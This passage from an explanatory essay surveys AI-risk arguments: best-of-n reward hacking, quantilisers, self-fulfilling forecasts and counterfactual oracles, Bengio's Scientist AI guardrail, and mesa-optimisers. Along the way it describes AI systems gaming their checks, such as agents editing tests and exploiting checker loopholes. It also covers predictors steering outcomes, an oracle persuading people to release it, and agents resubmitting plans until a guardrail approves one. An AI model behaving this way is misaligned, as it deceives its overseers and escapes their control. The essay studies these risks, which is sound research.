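On this argument, a model without wants can start a catastrophe, so keeping wants out of the model is not enough to make it safe. Veedrac adds in the comments that a dog is also an agent, and being one doesn't make it dangerous. Agency is mainly a way of using power, which comes from optimisation.

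The last premise is false in the story as told, and Veedrac admits that it is easier not to run the code when no agent is trying to get it run. That protection depends on people reading code before they run it. One commenter predicted that somebody would build a tool to run such code at the press of a button, and programs that call models in a loop are now common. The runaway ending is much more speculative because it requires a lot of unsupervised code to work together.

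### Which good answers are dangerous?

The premise about effective answers also needs defending, because many excellent answers are harmless. One commenter on Veedrac's essay gave the example of measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom. The equipment might be dangerous, but the answer is only a number on paper. Veedrac replied that the number is safe because there is so little room for it to be anything else. A program that gets the measurement made has far more room, since it can act on the world in many ways. The commenter came to a similar view, reasoning that people can live only within narrow ranges of temperature, oxygen and much else, and that pushing one quantity to an extreme tends to push others out of range. For instance, a baseball that travels fast enough gives off radiation.

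Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, makes a stronger claim in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He considers a plan picked at random from every plan that anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely to be picked. The plan is known only to succeed at something far beyond present abilities, such as inventing a fast way to run a human brain as software. Bensinger thinks that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. He argues that such a hard task requires knowledge and technology with many other dangerous uses. He also argues that a plan is more likely to work if it gathers resources and removes threats, and that people use resources and are a possible threat.

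A commenter on Bensinger's essay doubted that most short plans that succeed would be lethal, because seizing the world's resources takes extra steps, which make a plan longer. Nobody can count the plans, so both sides are relying on intuition. The essay's argument is most convincing for tasks so hard that every known method fails. It gives little reason to fear a very good answer to a question about making paperclips, unless the person asking wants an extremely large number of them.

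### Fraud as the winning strategy

In Veedrac's story, the selection happened during training, before anyone mentioned paperclips. Davis describes a system that keeps searching while it is in use. The design resembles AlphaZero, where a search uses a learned function's ratings of positions to look ahead, and the function is then fitted to what the search found. Davis imagines a real-world version whose function predicts how much money each action will add to a bank account. If the search finds that fraud adds money, the function learns this and steers the system towards more fraud.

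The function has generalised as expected, and it correctly predicts that fraud raises the balance. The mistake was to choose the balance as the target, much as cost was the wrong target for the hospital score. But the hospital score only ranked existing patients, and nobody searched for people who would cost a lot without being ill. A search over actions looks for high scores, so it can find actions that score well without serving the real aim, even when such actions are rare.

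Suppose a system draws n strategies at random from those a business might try, scores each by predicted profit and carries out the highest scorer. This method is called best-of-n sampling. Suppose also that 1 strategy in 1,000 is fraudulent and that every fraudulent strategy outscores every honest one. The system then carries out an honest strategy only if all n draws are honest, which has a probability of 0.999^n, so fraud becomes more likely as n grows.

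| Strategies drawn | Chance that the winner is fraudulent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The scoring function and the source of the strategies are the same in every row. Someone who tested the system with ten draws would probably see nothing wrong.

This effect has a limit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n can only return outputs the underlying model might have produced anyway, and that its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on the exploit's rarity and the number of draws. It can't make any output more than n times as likely. If one strategy in a billion were fraudulent, the best of 10,000 would be fraudulent at most once in 100,000 runs.

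### When more searching helps

Selection finds better honest answers as well as better frauds, so some searching usually pays. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three possible answers. Two are common, with probabilities of 49% each and true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and a quality of only 0.4. The score mixes quality with an irrelevant feature that the rare answer has in abundance, so the three answers score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. For the two common answers the score is a good guide. Applying best-of-n to these figures gives the following averages for the chosen answer:

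| Answers drawn | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Up to four draws, selection mostly replaces the mediocre common answer with the good one, and after that it mostly replaces the good one with the rare bad one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking by this pattern. It occurs when, past some threshold, true quality falls while the score continues to rise.

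Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set doesn't always lower quality. The effect depends on whether the very highest scores come from quality or from mistakes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reports simulations with up to 65,536 draws, in which each score was the true value plus a random error. When the errors followed the normal distribution, where huge errors almost never occur, the true value of the highest-scoring draw kept rising with more draws. When they followed the Lévy distribution, which often produces enormous errors, the highest-scoring draw was never noticeably better than a random one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reaches a similar result for questions with right and wrong answers, where the outcome depends on how the top-scoring correct answers compare with the top-scoring wrong ones.

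Evidence from a working system is fairly reassuring. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) describes a language model that worked through computer tasks while a second model chose among several possible actions at each turn. The researchers checked all 2,300 successful attempts for cheating, such as editing the tests that decide success. They flagged 17, and no best-of-n setting had a significantly different rate of flagged attempts from its baseline. The fraud calculation assumes that the scorer ranks fraud first. This selector evidently did not usually do that, although it did choose the shortcut on one task.

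### Choosing a good answer instead of the best

If the danger lies in the very highest-ranked answers, a system could avoid always choosing the top one. Jessica Taylor of MIRI developed this idea in a 2016 paper on what she called quantilisers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced and summarised her work. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected value, keeps the top 1% (or some other share) and picks one of those at random.

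In the fraud example, the top 1% of 1,000 equally likely strategies is ten strategies, one of which is fraudulent. The quantiliser therefore commits fraud 10% of the time, whereas a system that always took the highest-scoring strategy would do so every time. In general, discarding 99% of the probability makes each remaining action 100 times as likely as before and rules out the rest. The quantiliser therefore causes at most 100 times as much harm on average as the base distribution, however wrong the score is. *When to use quantilization* explains another of Taylor's results, that quantilising achieves the highest expected score of all the methods that respect such a limit on every action.

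A 10% chance of fraud is still terrible, so the guarantee is valuable only if disasters are very rare in the base distribution. If they make up one action in a million, the quantiliser's risk is at most 1 in 10,000. Repetition also weakens the protection, since a 10% risk taken 20 times independently gives an 88% chance of at least one fraud. MIRI itself warns that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games and depend strongly on the choice of base distribution.

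That dependence matters for the paperclip program. MIRI suggests that a quantiliser could avoid handing its task to a more ruthless optimiser if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution. Writing a program that calls a language model over and over would have been bizarre for office workers in 2015 but is ordinary work for programmers today, so a base distribution fitted to those programmers' behaviour would give less protection.

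The limit also applies to success. If people's attempts at some feat succeed one time in a million, a quantiliser that keeps the top 1% will succeed at most one time in 10,000. It is therefore of little use for the very hard tasks that worry Bensinger. Davis similarly recommends searching no harder than a system's representation of value can support, but he concedes that careful designs may lose out to systems that search harder.

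### Can optimisation and agency come apart?

Some critics think these arguments play down agents too much. Bensinger calls it a misconception that the danger comes from something murky about "agents", but Ngo objected that agents that try to achieve goals are exactly what he worries about. A commenter on Veedrac's essay called it clearly false that agency and optimisation are independent. The commenter argued mainly that people have to think while carrying out a plan, as well as while making it. With unlimited intelligence, a system that gives advice and one that acts may differ by only one line of code, but that limiting case is a poor guide to realistic systems.

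Veedrac answered that the program in the story calls the model again at every step instead of following a finished plan, so the reasoning happens in the model. The model can be good at suggesting the next action without taking it.

The chess network described earlier partly supports Veedrac, because the code that turns its estimates into moves is trivial. But a chess program sees the whole board before each move, while someone building a factory or breaking into a bank has to learn along the way and recover from surprises. A plan written in advance loses much of its value when something unexpected happens, and the people following it have many chances to stop. A single answer is therefore most dangerous when it sets up something that can adapt by itself. That fits the title of Veedrac's essay, but it also means that agency is more than a convenient way to deliver the harm.

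### Typical answers and optimal answers

Another objection to the story is that training on human text rewards a model for predicting what people write, which is seldom the best possible answer. If one writer in a million would answer the paperclip question with a program that calls a language model, an accurate predictor will give that answer one time in a million. Quintin Pope raised a related objection to Bensinger's random plans, arguing that training does not pick a network at random from all those that fit the data, and that human plans don't look like random plans either.

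Veedrac partly anticipates this in the story. The prompt introduces a conversation with a smart and helpful language model, so the typical continuation is whatever such a model would say. But the model's training text contains few answers far better than any person could give, and Veedrac says explicitly that nothing ever optimised the model to give them.

Reinforcement learning on checked answers can make an extremely unusual answer the typical one. In this kind of training, a computer checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones, whether or not a person would have written them. In a simplified version, each round draws pairs of answers from the model, keeps the higher-scoring answer in each pair, and fits the model to the answers kept. If a one-in-a-million answer always scores highest and the fitting is perfect, its share roughly doubles each round while it is still rare. After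 20 rounds, the model gives this answer 65% of the time in a single draw, the same chance as if someone took the best of 1,048,576 draws from the original model.

How much harm this can do depends on the check. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes work with AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to propose solutions to mathematical problems and an automatic checker to score them. AlphaEvolve searches for solutions rather than training the model, but like training, the search favours whatever the checker scores highly. It made real discoveries, but it also exploited loopholes, for instance when the checker tested a condition only at separate points although it was supposed to hold everywhere. A curve that must stay above zero can then pass while dipping below zero between those points. The researchers found that designing a checker without such loopholes was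 one of the keys to new results.

A mathematician can close this kind of gap by writing a stricter check. No one has a complete check for advice on getting rich or running a factory, so a score for such advice will leave something out. Training only on mathematics and code would avoid the problem if the model still gave typical advice about everything else. Whether it would depends on how the training generalises, because the checked problems include no requests for such advice.

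## Would a predictor trained for accuracy try to influence what it predicts?

A forecast that people act on can come true because it describes what was going to happen anyway, or because it is a performative prediction, one that helps to bring the outcome about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The tumour model described earlier was also performative, but its training had finished before anyone used it. If training takes account of such effects, it could favour forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict.

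### Forecasting a bank failure

Suppose a forecaster publishes the chance that a certain kind of bank will fail within a year. Without a forecast, 20% of these banks fail. A forecast of up to 50% worries some depositors and adds a third of its value to the failure rate, so a forecast of 30% leads to a rate of 20% + 10% = 30%. A forecast above 50% starts a run, and 99% of the banks fail.

Two forecasts are self-consistent, meaning that they match the failure rate they lead to. These are 30% and 99%. To score a forecast, count a failure as 1 and a survival as 0, and take the squared error. If a bank fails with probability p after a forecast of q, the expected squared error is

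p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first term measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and the second is zero when q equals p. A forecaster normally has no influence over the first term, so the honest forecast, q = p, gives the lowest expected squared error. In this example the forecast also changes p, so a forecaster can lower the error by making the outcome more predictable.

| Published forecast | Failure rate | Expected squared error |
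|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23.3% | 0.197 |
| 20% | 26.7% | 0.200 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.210 |
| 60% | 99% | 0.162 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.0099 |

The forecasts of 30% and 99% are equally truthful, but the squared error of the 99% forecast is about 21 times smaller. Even a forecast of 60%, which is badly wrong, scores better than 30%. A forecast of 10% also scores better, because it alarms fewer depositors and makes survival more predictable. A forecast that made survival 99% certain would score as well as one that made failure 99% certain, so squared error does not favour disaster as such.

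Perdomo and colleagues define two standards. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that this one led to. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data it would itself lead to. In the bank example, 30% and 99% are both stable, but only 99% is optimal.

An optimal forecast can also be dishonest. In an example from the same paper, a coin would land heads 70% of the time without the forecast's influence, but the forecast moderately shifts the coin's bias. The paper's formulas give a stable forecast of 75%, at which the coin does land heads 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is 83%, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. Exaggerating lowers the forecast's score slightly through lost accuracy but raises it more by making heads more likely.

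### Which kinds of training favour 99%?

Ordinary training uses a fixed record of banks that failed or survived. Gradient descent changes the forecast but not those outcomes, so training never compares the rows of the table. If nobody had published a forecast for those banks, the fitted function would give 20%.

Publishing that forecast raises the failure rate to 26.7%. If somebody refits the function to the new data and publishes the result, the rate rises to 28.9%. Repeating this raises it to 29.6%, and it eventually settles at 30%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges to a stable model if the loss has a suitable shape and the world doesn't react too strongly to changes in the model. Otherwise refitting may never settle. For instance, if regulators rescued every bank with a forecast above 50% and neglected the rest, forecasts above 50% would always prove too high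 and the others too low.

Refitting can still end in disaster by accident. If an early mistake leads someone to publish a forecast of 60%, then a run follows, the next fit gives 99%, and all later data confirm it. This happens because of where the process started, since refitting does not search for the forecast with the smallest error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable models converge to the one with the highest performative loss.

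The danger is greater when people select forecasters by their results in use. Suppose a company tries two forecasters in separate regions, one publishing 30% and the other 99%, and keeps whichever has the smaller average error. It will keep the one publishing 99%, which ruins the banks by starting runs. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting it or either forecaster planning anything. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the accuracy of published forecasts could have the same effect, if the model ever published a forecast high enough to start a run during training.

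Testing the chosen forecaster for accuracy would not expose the problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* observes that it is hard to fault a prediction that came true, and even harder to fault a long run of them.

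Researchers on performative prediction sometimes aim for the outcome that is worrying here. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field as a search for algorithms whose models do well on the data those models induce. This aim is sensible for a traffic forecast, since drivers will react to it anyway, but in the bank example it means choosing the bottom row of the table.

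### Answers that nobody reads

Writers on AI risk came to this problem through the idea of an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) describes a forecasting system meant only to maximise accuracy. According to *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, the system's forecasts become self-fulfilling, and it nudges the world towards being easier to predict. Making the world easier to predict corresponds to lowering p(1 − p) in the formula above.

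Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a remedy in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), two years before the story. As a worst case, they assume a superhumanly intelligent oracle that maximises its reward and could talk people into releasing it. Their "counterfactual oracle" earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads. In a small, random share of cases, a machine hides the answer, waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases, people switch the oracle off without a reward and then read its answer. The oracle gains nothing by influencing readers, so its best policy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the answer.

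In a small experiment, a network was trained to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. While forecasts stayed hidden, profits ranged from 0 to 25. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 and the network published a forecast of 6, the company earned 7.8. The self-consistent forecast for that company, meaning the one that would have come true once published, was 10.5. After training, the network's error was close to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

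This gap is a drawback of the design. In the bank example, a counterfactual oracle would answer 20%, which would be wrong as soon as anyone published it. *Contest* warns that such an oracle's answer is "about another world, that we don't inhabit".

The design has other limits. An answer about a medical treatment is useful only if somebody tries the treatment in the cases where the answer stays hidden. And if people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle's best answer has to account for the effect of the second oracle.

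Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which picks from a short list of answers that people believe to be safe. The restriction makes persuasion harder, but it doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. If the oracle names a stock as next week's best performer, investors may buy the stock and make the answer true.

Rewarding an oracle only for hidden answers may not be enough to make it ignore its influence. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes an oracle blind to its own effects as ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default. One reason may be that training only on hidden answers does not determine what the network does when people will read the answer, the same gap in training as in the corridor example.

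### Experiments on hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether common training methods lead models to make their own future data easier when they can. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the score, and hidden if the training method would not produce that behaviour more often than by chance, however much training took place.

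In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers each round. Both numbers average zero, and the learner's loss is the squared error. The best prediction for any single round is zero for both. But if the prediction for one number is above 0.5, the other number will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average loss of 2 per round. Always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the first number and zero for the second reduces that to about 1.25.

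The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Always cooperating therefore earns 0 per round, and always defecting earns −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the training methods to count only the current reward, so a learner that works as intended should defect.

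Plain gradient descent passed the first test, and a plain reinforcement learning method passed the second. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They left the loss and the rewards unchanged, but with large populations the learners often failed both tests, and more frequent copying led to more failures.

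Copying has this effect because it compares learners whose scores already reflect their own past behaviour, much as the company compared its two forecasters. The effect can occur even if copying happens after every round and uses only a single round's score, because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round and so tends to have a better score.

Q-learning failed the second test in three of five runs even without a population, and cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in those runs. Because the learner mostly repeats its previous action, cooperation usually follows cooperation and earns 0, while defection usually follows defection and earns −0.5. Q-learning's estimated values for the two actions can therefore be about equal, although defecting is always better in the current round. The learners in this test had only one or two adjustable numbers, so they cannot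 have been planning.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site. A small network predicted which type of article each user would click, and the site used its predictions to choose the top article. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in that topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. With population-based training, the network became accurate faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users shifted faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated the site.

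The researchers built some drift into the simulation, so the result concerns how much selection adds to it. Population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training at low accuracy, and more only when accuracy was above 60%. If that pattern holds outside the simulation, tests on weak models could be falsely reassuring.

The researchers also tried to remedy this by rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that another learner would benefit from each one's influence. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of plain training, except for cooperation rates of up to 20% with small populations and very frequent copying. It did not work well on the simulated news site.

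These toy experiments can't establish how often large models exploit such effects. They do show that the loss alone doesn't determine whether a predictor will influence its data, because the same loss produced different behaviour under different training methods. Language models are initially trained on a fixed collection of text, which is closer to the methods that passed. But a company that tests several versions on live users and keeps the most successful one is running a manual form of population-based training.

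### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues, who give the fullest current defence of a predictor without goals, would forbid that kind of selection. The central part of their design, Scientist AI, is a Predictor that gives the probability that a statement is true in a given context. The correct answer is fixed before training starts, because it follows by Bayes' rule from a fixed dataset and a set of starting probabilities for how the world might work. The Predictor is trained to match this answer, the Bayesian posterior, as closely as possible.

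Training must be consequence-invariant, meaning it never selects a model for the real-world effects of deploying its outputs. Developers must not reward the Predictor for what happens after it answers, or choose between saved versions by their accuracy in use. They may add the results of its answers to the dataset for a later training run, but not to the dataset for the current one.

The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. For the banks, it could predict that publishing 30% would lead to a 30% failure rate and that publishing 99% would lead to a 99% failure rate. Scaffold code around the Predictor would then choose which forecast to publish by explicit rules, such as taking the less harmful one. Somebody still has to choose between the two outcomes, but people could inspect the rules behind the choice.

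The paper also defines consequence-invariance mathematically. Roughly, the training must treat two possible futures alike if the starting probabilities give no reason to tell them apart. In one example, a marker moves left or right along a line, and each published forecast influences the next step. Left and right are mirror images, so a predictor with this symmetry can't push the marker towards +5 from both sides. It could still push the marker towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The design requires this symmetry only in the training process, since a half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors. Bengio and colleagues admit the symmetry would be hard to verify from the outside.

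### Separating facts from claims

Most text records what people have said, often for a purpose. Scientist AI would therefore label every item in its dataset either as a fact, such as a measurement or a proof, or as a report of what somebody said. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company stating that its product is safe. The dataset would record only that the company said this, and training would make the Predictor treat "the product is safe" as one possible explanation for the statement.

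The labels should let people ask whether the product is safe and get an estimate based on all the evidence, instead of a guess at what a company would say. They are also meant to stop the Predictor from adopting the goals of the people whose words it learns from.

The labelling step has a list of requirements but no algorithm yet. It would have to sort an enormous amount of text correctly and treat each item as somebody's claim unless there was good reason to count it as a fact. The design also requires developers to train the Predictor from scratch instead of starting from an existing language model.

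### The guardrail and the safety bound

Before the scaffold releases an answer, a guardrail compares the odds of a specified harm with and without the release. If the harm is a bank failure, the odds are 1 to 4 with no forecast, 3 to 7 after a forecast of 30%, and 99 to 1 after a forecast of 99%. Suppose the guardrail blocks any answer that at least doubles the odds. It will release the forecast of 30%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.7, and block the forecast of 99%, which multiplies them by 396.

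The guardrail gets these estimates from the Predictor, so it fails if the Predictor underestimates harm in the wrong places. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of the harm above a limit set by the designers. The Bayesian posterior serves as the judge of how far the odds rise. The main theorem limits the chance of ending up with such a Predictor at any point in training:

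chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Setting a network's parameters at random could produce many different predictors, which can be sorted into groups with nearly the same loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C_bad is a limit on how much training can multiply that share within a group. As an invented example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in every group, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times as common, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times as common, the limit would be 100%, which is uninformative.

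The proof is only a few lines long because the theorem assumes that a limit like C_bad exists. The substantive argument is about why both numbers should be small.

For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues point out that serious harm requires many mistakes that fit together. In their example, for a mental health chatbot to badly harm 100 healthy users, the guardrail would have to approve about 100 harmful replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given one of these 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

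That tiny number comes almost entirely from assuming that the mistakes are independent. Bengio and colleagues call this assumption a rough heuristic, and the theorem doesn't need it. A network uses the same parameters to answer every question, so its mistakes are likely to be related. If 1% of predictors generally underestimated slow psychological harm, they might make most of the 10,000 mistakes together, and R_shell could be close to 1%. The hospital score made thousands of similar errors because of a single badly chosen label. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the harmful mistakes have little effect on the loss.

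On this argument, C_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal towards harm. Training could make dangerous predictors more common only if some feature it favours for other reasons happened to correlate with danger. This is a good reason not to expect the kind of selection that picked the worse bank forecaster, but a less convincing reason to expect any particular small value of C_bad.

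Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither number can be computed in practice. A network with random parameters almost never predicts well, so random sampling would not find the low-loss predictors needed to estimate R_shell. They suggest looking for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would show that R_shell is not small, but the search could not prove that R_shell is small even if it found none.

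### What if an optimiser forms inside?

Training that never rewards real-world effects might still happen to produce a mesa-optimiser, a learned model that runs its own search. Bengio and colleagues reply that, to be dangerous, a mesa-optimiser would need the same coordinated pattern of wrong safety estimates as any other dangerous predictor, and that training doesn't help it find one.

The proposal's second safeguard is a companion model called the Explainer. It proposes possible explanations in plain language, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. An inner optimiser would have to reveal itself in these explanations or make coordinated errors, which the loss would penalise.

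This reply works fairly well against an optimiser whose goal often conflicts with accurate prediction, because training would keep correcting it. It is weaker against one that answers honestly almost all the time. A single goal could coordinate all 10,000 mistakes, so multiplying small probabilities would greatly understate the danger. Those mistakes would also barely affect a loss averaged over an enormous number of questions. The design does require training to give substantial weight to questions about safety, which helps if those questions resemble the ones asked in use. But the bound cannot show that inner optimisers are rare, and C_bad is large if training tends to produce them.

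### What the argument leaves out

The argument also assumes that a guardrail using the ideal posterior would keep the total risk low, but checking each answer separately does not guarantee this. If every released answer can raise the odds of harm by 10%, then 100 answers can multiply the odds by 1.1^100, or nearly 14,000. Bengio and colleagues say that designers must separately check or assume that the total risk is low for each use. The posterior can also underestimate a danger if the dataset contains little evidence about it.

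The argument does not cover some kinds of harm, such as those from deliberate misuse, inputs designed to fool the Predictor, agents built on top of it, and errors caused by too little data or computing power. It also applies only to a single Predictor, not to several that interact.

Leaving out agents is a serious limitation, because supervising them is one of the main uses proposed for the Predictor. Lu and Bengio describe an agent that wants to install a software patch. The Predictor would estimate whether the patch will fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and fixed rules would then decide whether the agent may install it. An agent that keeps revising its plan until a version is approved is also searching for the Predictor's mistakes. If this guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, an agent that submits 1,000 independent harmful plans has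 a 63% chance of getting at least one approved.

LawZero, the research organisation where Bengio and several of his co-authors work, has not yet reported a trained Predictor. The safety paper, dated July 2026, contains definitions, proofs and informal arguments but no experiments, and in September Lu and Bengio were still referring to Scientist AI's "design requirements". Bengio and colleagues suggest training an existing language model further on labelled data with the new objective, to see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. That experiment would test whether the labelling works, but it would not measure R_shell or C_bad for a Predictor trained from scratch.

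## Could a function fitted to data contain an agent?

The safety bound that Bengio and colleagues propose for their Predictor gives little assurance if training tends to produce inner optimisers. Nobody in this debate denies that training could produce one, because a function can carry out almost any computation, including planning. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training would produce a planner that nobody asked for, and about what its goal would be.

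### A search that nobody programmed

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the purpose that a designer or training process gives a system from any goal that guides the system's own search. A bottle cap has a purpose but no goal, and the same is probably true of most image classifiers. Training searches for a network's parameters. If it produces a mesa-optimiser, the network also runs its own search every time someone uses it.

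The second search needs its own standard of success. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the base objective, which training uses to compare models, from the mesa-objective, which a mesa-optimiser uses to compare its own possible outputs. Programmers write down the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever led to good results during training.

In their example, training rewards a model for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn exactly the same reward. Now put the model in a maze with a blue door and some red objects that aren't doors. A model that searches for doors goes to the blue one, while a model that searches for red things goes just as skilfully to a red object. (It might also get lost, since nothing guarantees that its skill carries over.)

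The "go right" rule in the corridor failed in a similar way, and the system ended up against a wall. A model that searched for ways to reach the wrong goal would find a way round the wall, which is the main reason people worry more about an inner search than about a bad fixed rule. Getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective is called the inner alignment problem, and getting the base objective to match what people want is called the outer alignment problem. The system that learned to commit fraud because it was trained to increase a bank balance had an outer alignment problem.

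Hubinger and colleagues also compare training with evolution, though they don't expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny. Evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes. This produced plants with fixed responses and people whose brains make plans, including plans not to have children.

A mesa-optimiser, or inner optimiser, is a whole network that carries out a search algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues warn against picturing it as a small creature living inside the network. They also warn against inferring a search from behaviour, since even a bottle cap can be described as perfectly pursuing the "goal" of behaving like a bottle cap.

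### When would training favour a search?

A few simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so a search would add nothing. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to be more useful when a model keeps meeting new situations, and they support this with a toy calculation. It measures optimisation in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of remaining options. Training has P bits to spend. It uses f(x) of them to build a model that can do x bits of searching for itself, and spends the rest on tuning the model's habits for N different situations. Each situation then benefits from a total of

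(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. As an invented example, suppose training has 1,000 bits and a 30-bit search costs 600 of them to build.

| Number of situations | Habits only | Habits and a search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 bits | 70 bits |
| 100 | 10 bits | 34 bits |
| 1,000 | 1 bit | 30.4 bits |

The tuning is divided among the situations, but each one gets the full benefit of the search. The calculation assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy, which is often false. In the long corridor, for example, one comparison between two numbers was correct in all 999,000 cases. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the assumptions are questionable and offer the model as a sketch.

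"Risks from Learned Optimization" suggests that several conditions besides a preference for short descriptions would favour search. Large networks can represent more algorithms, and networks with memory can store intermediate results. Tasks that involve predicting people may also favour search, because a network that can work out what a planner will do could reuse the same computation to plan. Narrow tasks and a penalty on running time should make search less likely.

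Roughly speaking, each small step of gradient descent has to improve the model, and a partly built search algorithm may be useless. Training could therefore fail to produce a search algorithm even if a complete one would perform best.

Hubinger and colleagues guessed in 2019 that an ordinary network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network plays strongly, but this doesn't show whether the guess was right. Testing it requires experiments on what happens inside such networks.

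### Wheels made of little cars

Davis's essay, *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, partly replies to Yudkowsky's warning that training an AI on an exact loss function doesn't create an internal representation of that loss that the AI then pursues in new environments. Davis agrees, as the example of the fitted line shows, but wonders why anyone would want training to do that. A loss such as squared error also determines nothing without data to compute the error on. Davis therefore thinks people should ask how the network's outputs fill the gaps between its training examples, and that it is a mistake to picture training as a failed attempt to copy the loss into the network as its goal.

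The essay also cites the engineer Jack Gallagher, who compares the debate to discussing crash tests with people who insist that "the wheels must be made of little cars", because otherwise they couldn't move forward. A system might act intelligently even though none of its parts is an agent, just as a car moves without being made of smaller cars. Davis's own example is AlphaGo, the program that preceded AlphaZero. One fitted function suggests likely moves, a second estimates who is winning, and a search written by programmers uses both to choose a move. Here the agent is the whole system, and the code that does the searching is easy to identify.

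If agents arise only when people assemble them, a company that wants a plain predictor can get one by leaving out the other parts of an agent. But if agents can form during training, the company might get an agent without knowing it.

Gallagher's joke is a weaker objection to Hubinger and colleagues than to the idea of a hidden creature, because they claim only that the network as a whole may run a search, not that it needs an agent among its parts. We also know how a wheel works, whereas Davis concedes that nobody has a comparable understanding of how large networks do their tasks. In a later note, Davis adds that the essay was not meant to suggest that mathematics is harmless.

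### What a good fit leaves open

One reader pointed out in the essay's discussion that "function approximator" doesn't specify how the function is calculated. Training moves through many ways of calculating it, and in a game like chess, looking ahead is so useful that training may well arrive at one that searches through possible moves.

Another reader accepted that a perfectly fitted model would behave on its training data as if it were trying to minimise the loss. But this doesn't show that the model contains a search for low loss, or what it will do with other inputs, which are the ones people care about. In the corridor, for instance, the planner and the rule "go right" both had a loss of zero.

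The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that calling a model "just" a fitted function is like calling a program "just" a list of bits. With a suitable encoding, any AI is "just" a whole number, but that doesn't show that every AI is harmless. Davis never claimed that a function can't be an agent, which is the claim this objection defeats.

Davis expects training to find simple functions that fit the data. A more troublesome reply is that there is no theory of which functions are simple for a neural network. Suppose the inputs are strings of 100 zeros and ones, and the answer depends on whether five secret positions hold an odd number of ones, with occasional errors in the data. This rule can be stated in one sentence, but it is known to be hard to learn from examples. There are about 75 million ways to choose five positions, and a wrong choice predicts no better than chance, even if four of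 the five are correct. Gradient descent therefore has no partial success to build on. Protein folding looks far more complicated, yet networks have learned to predict it well.

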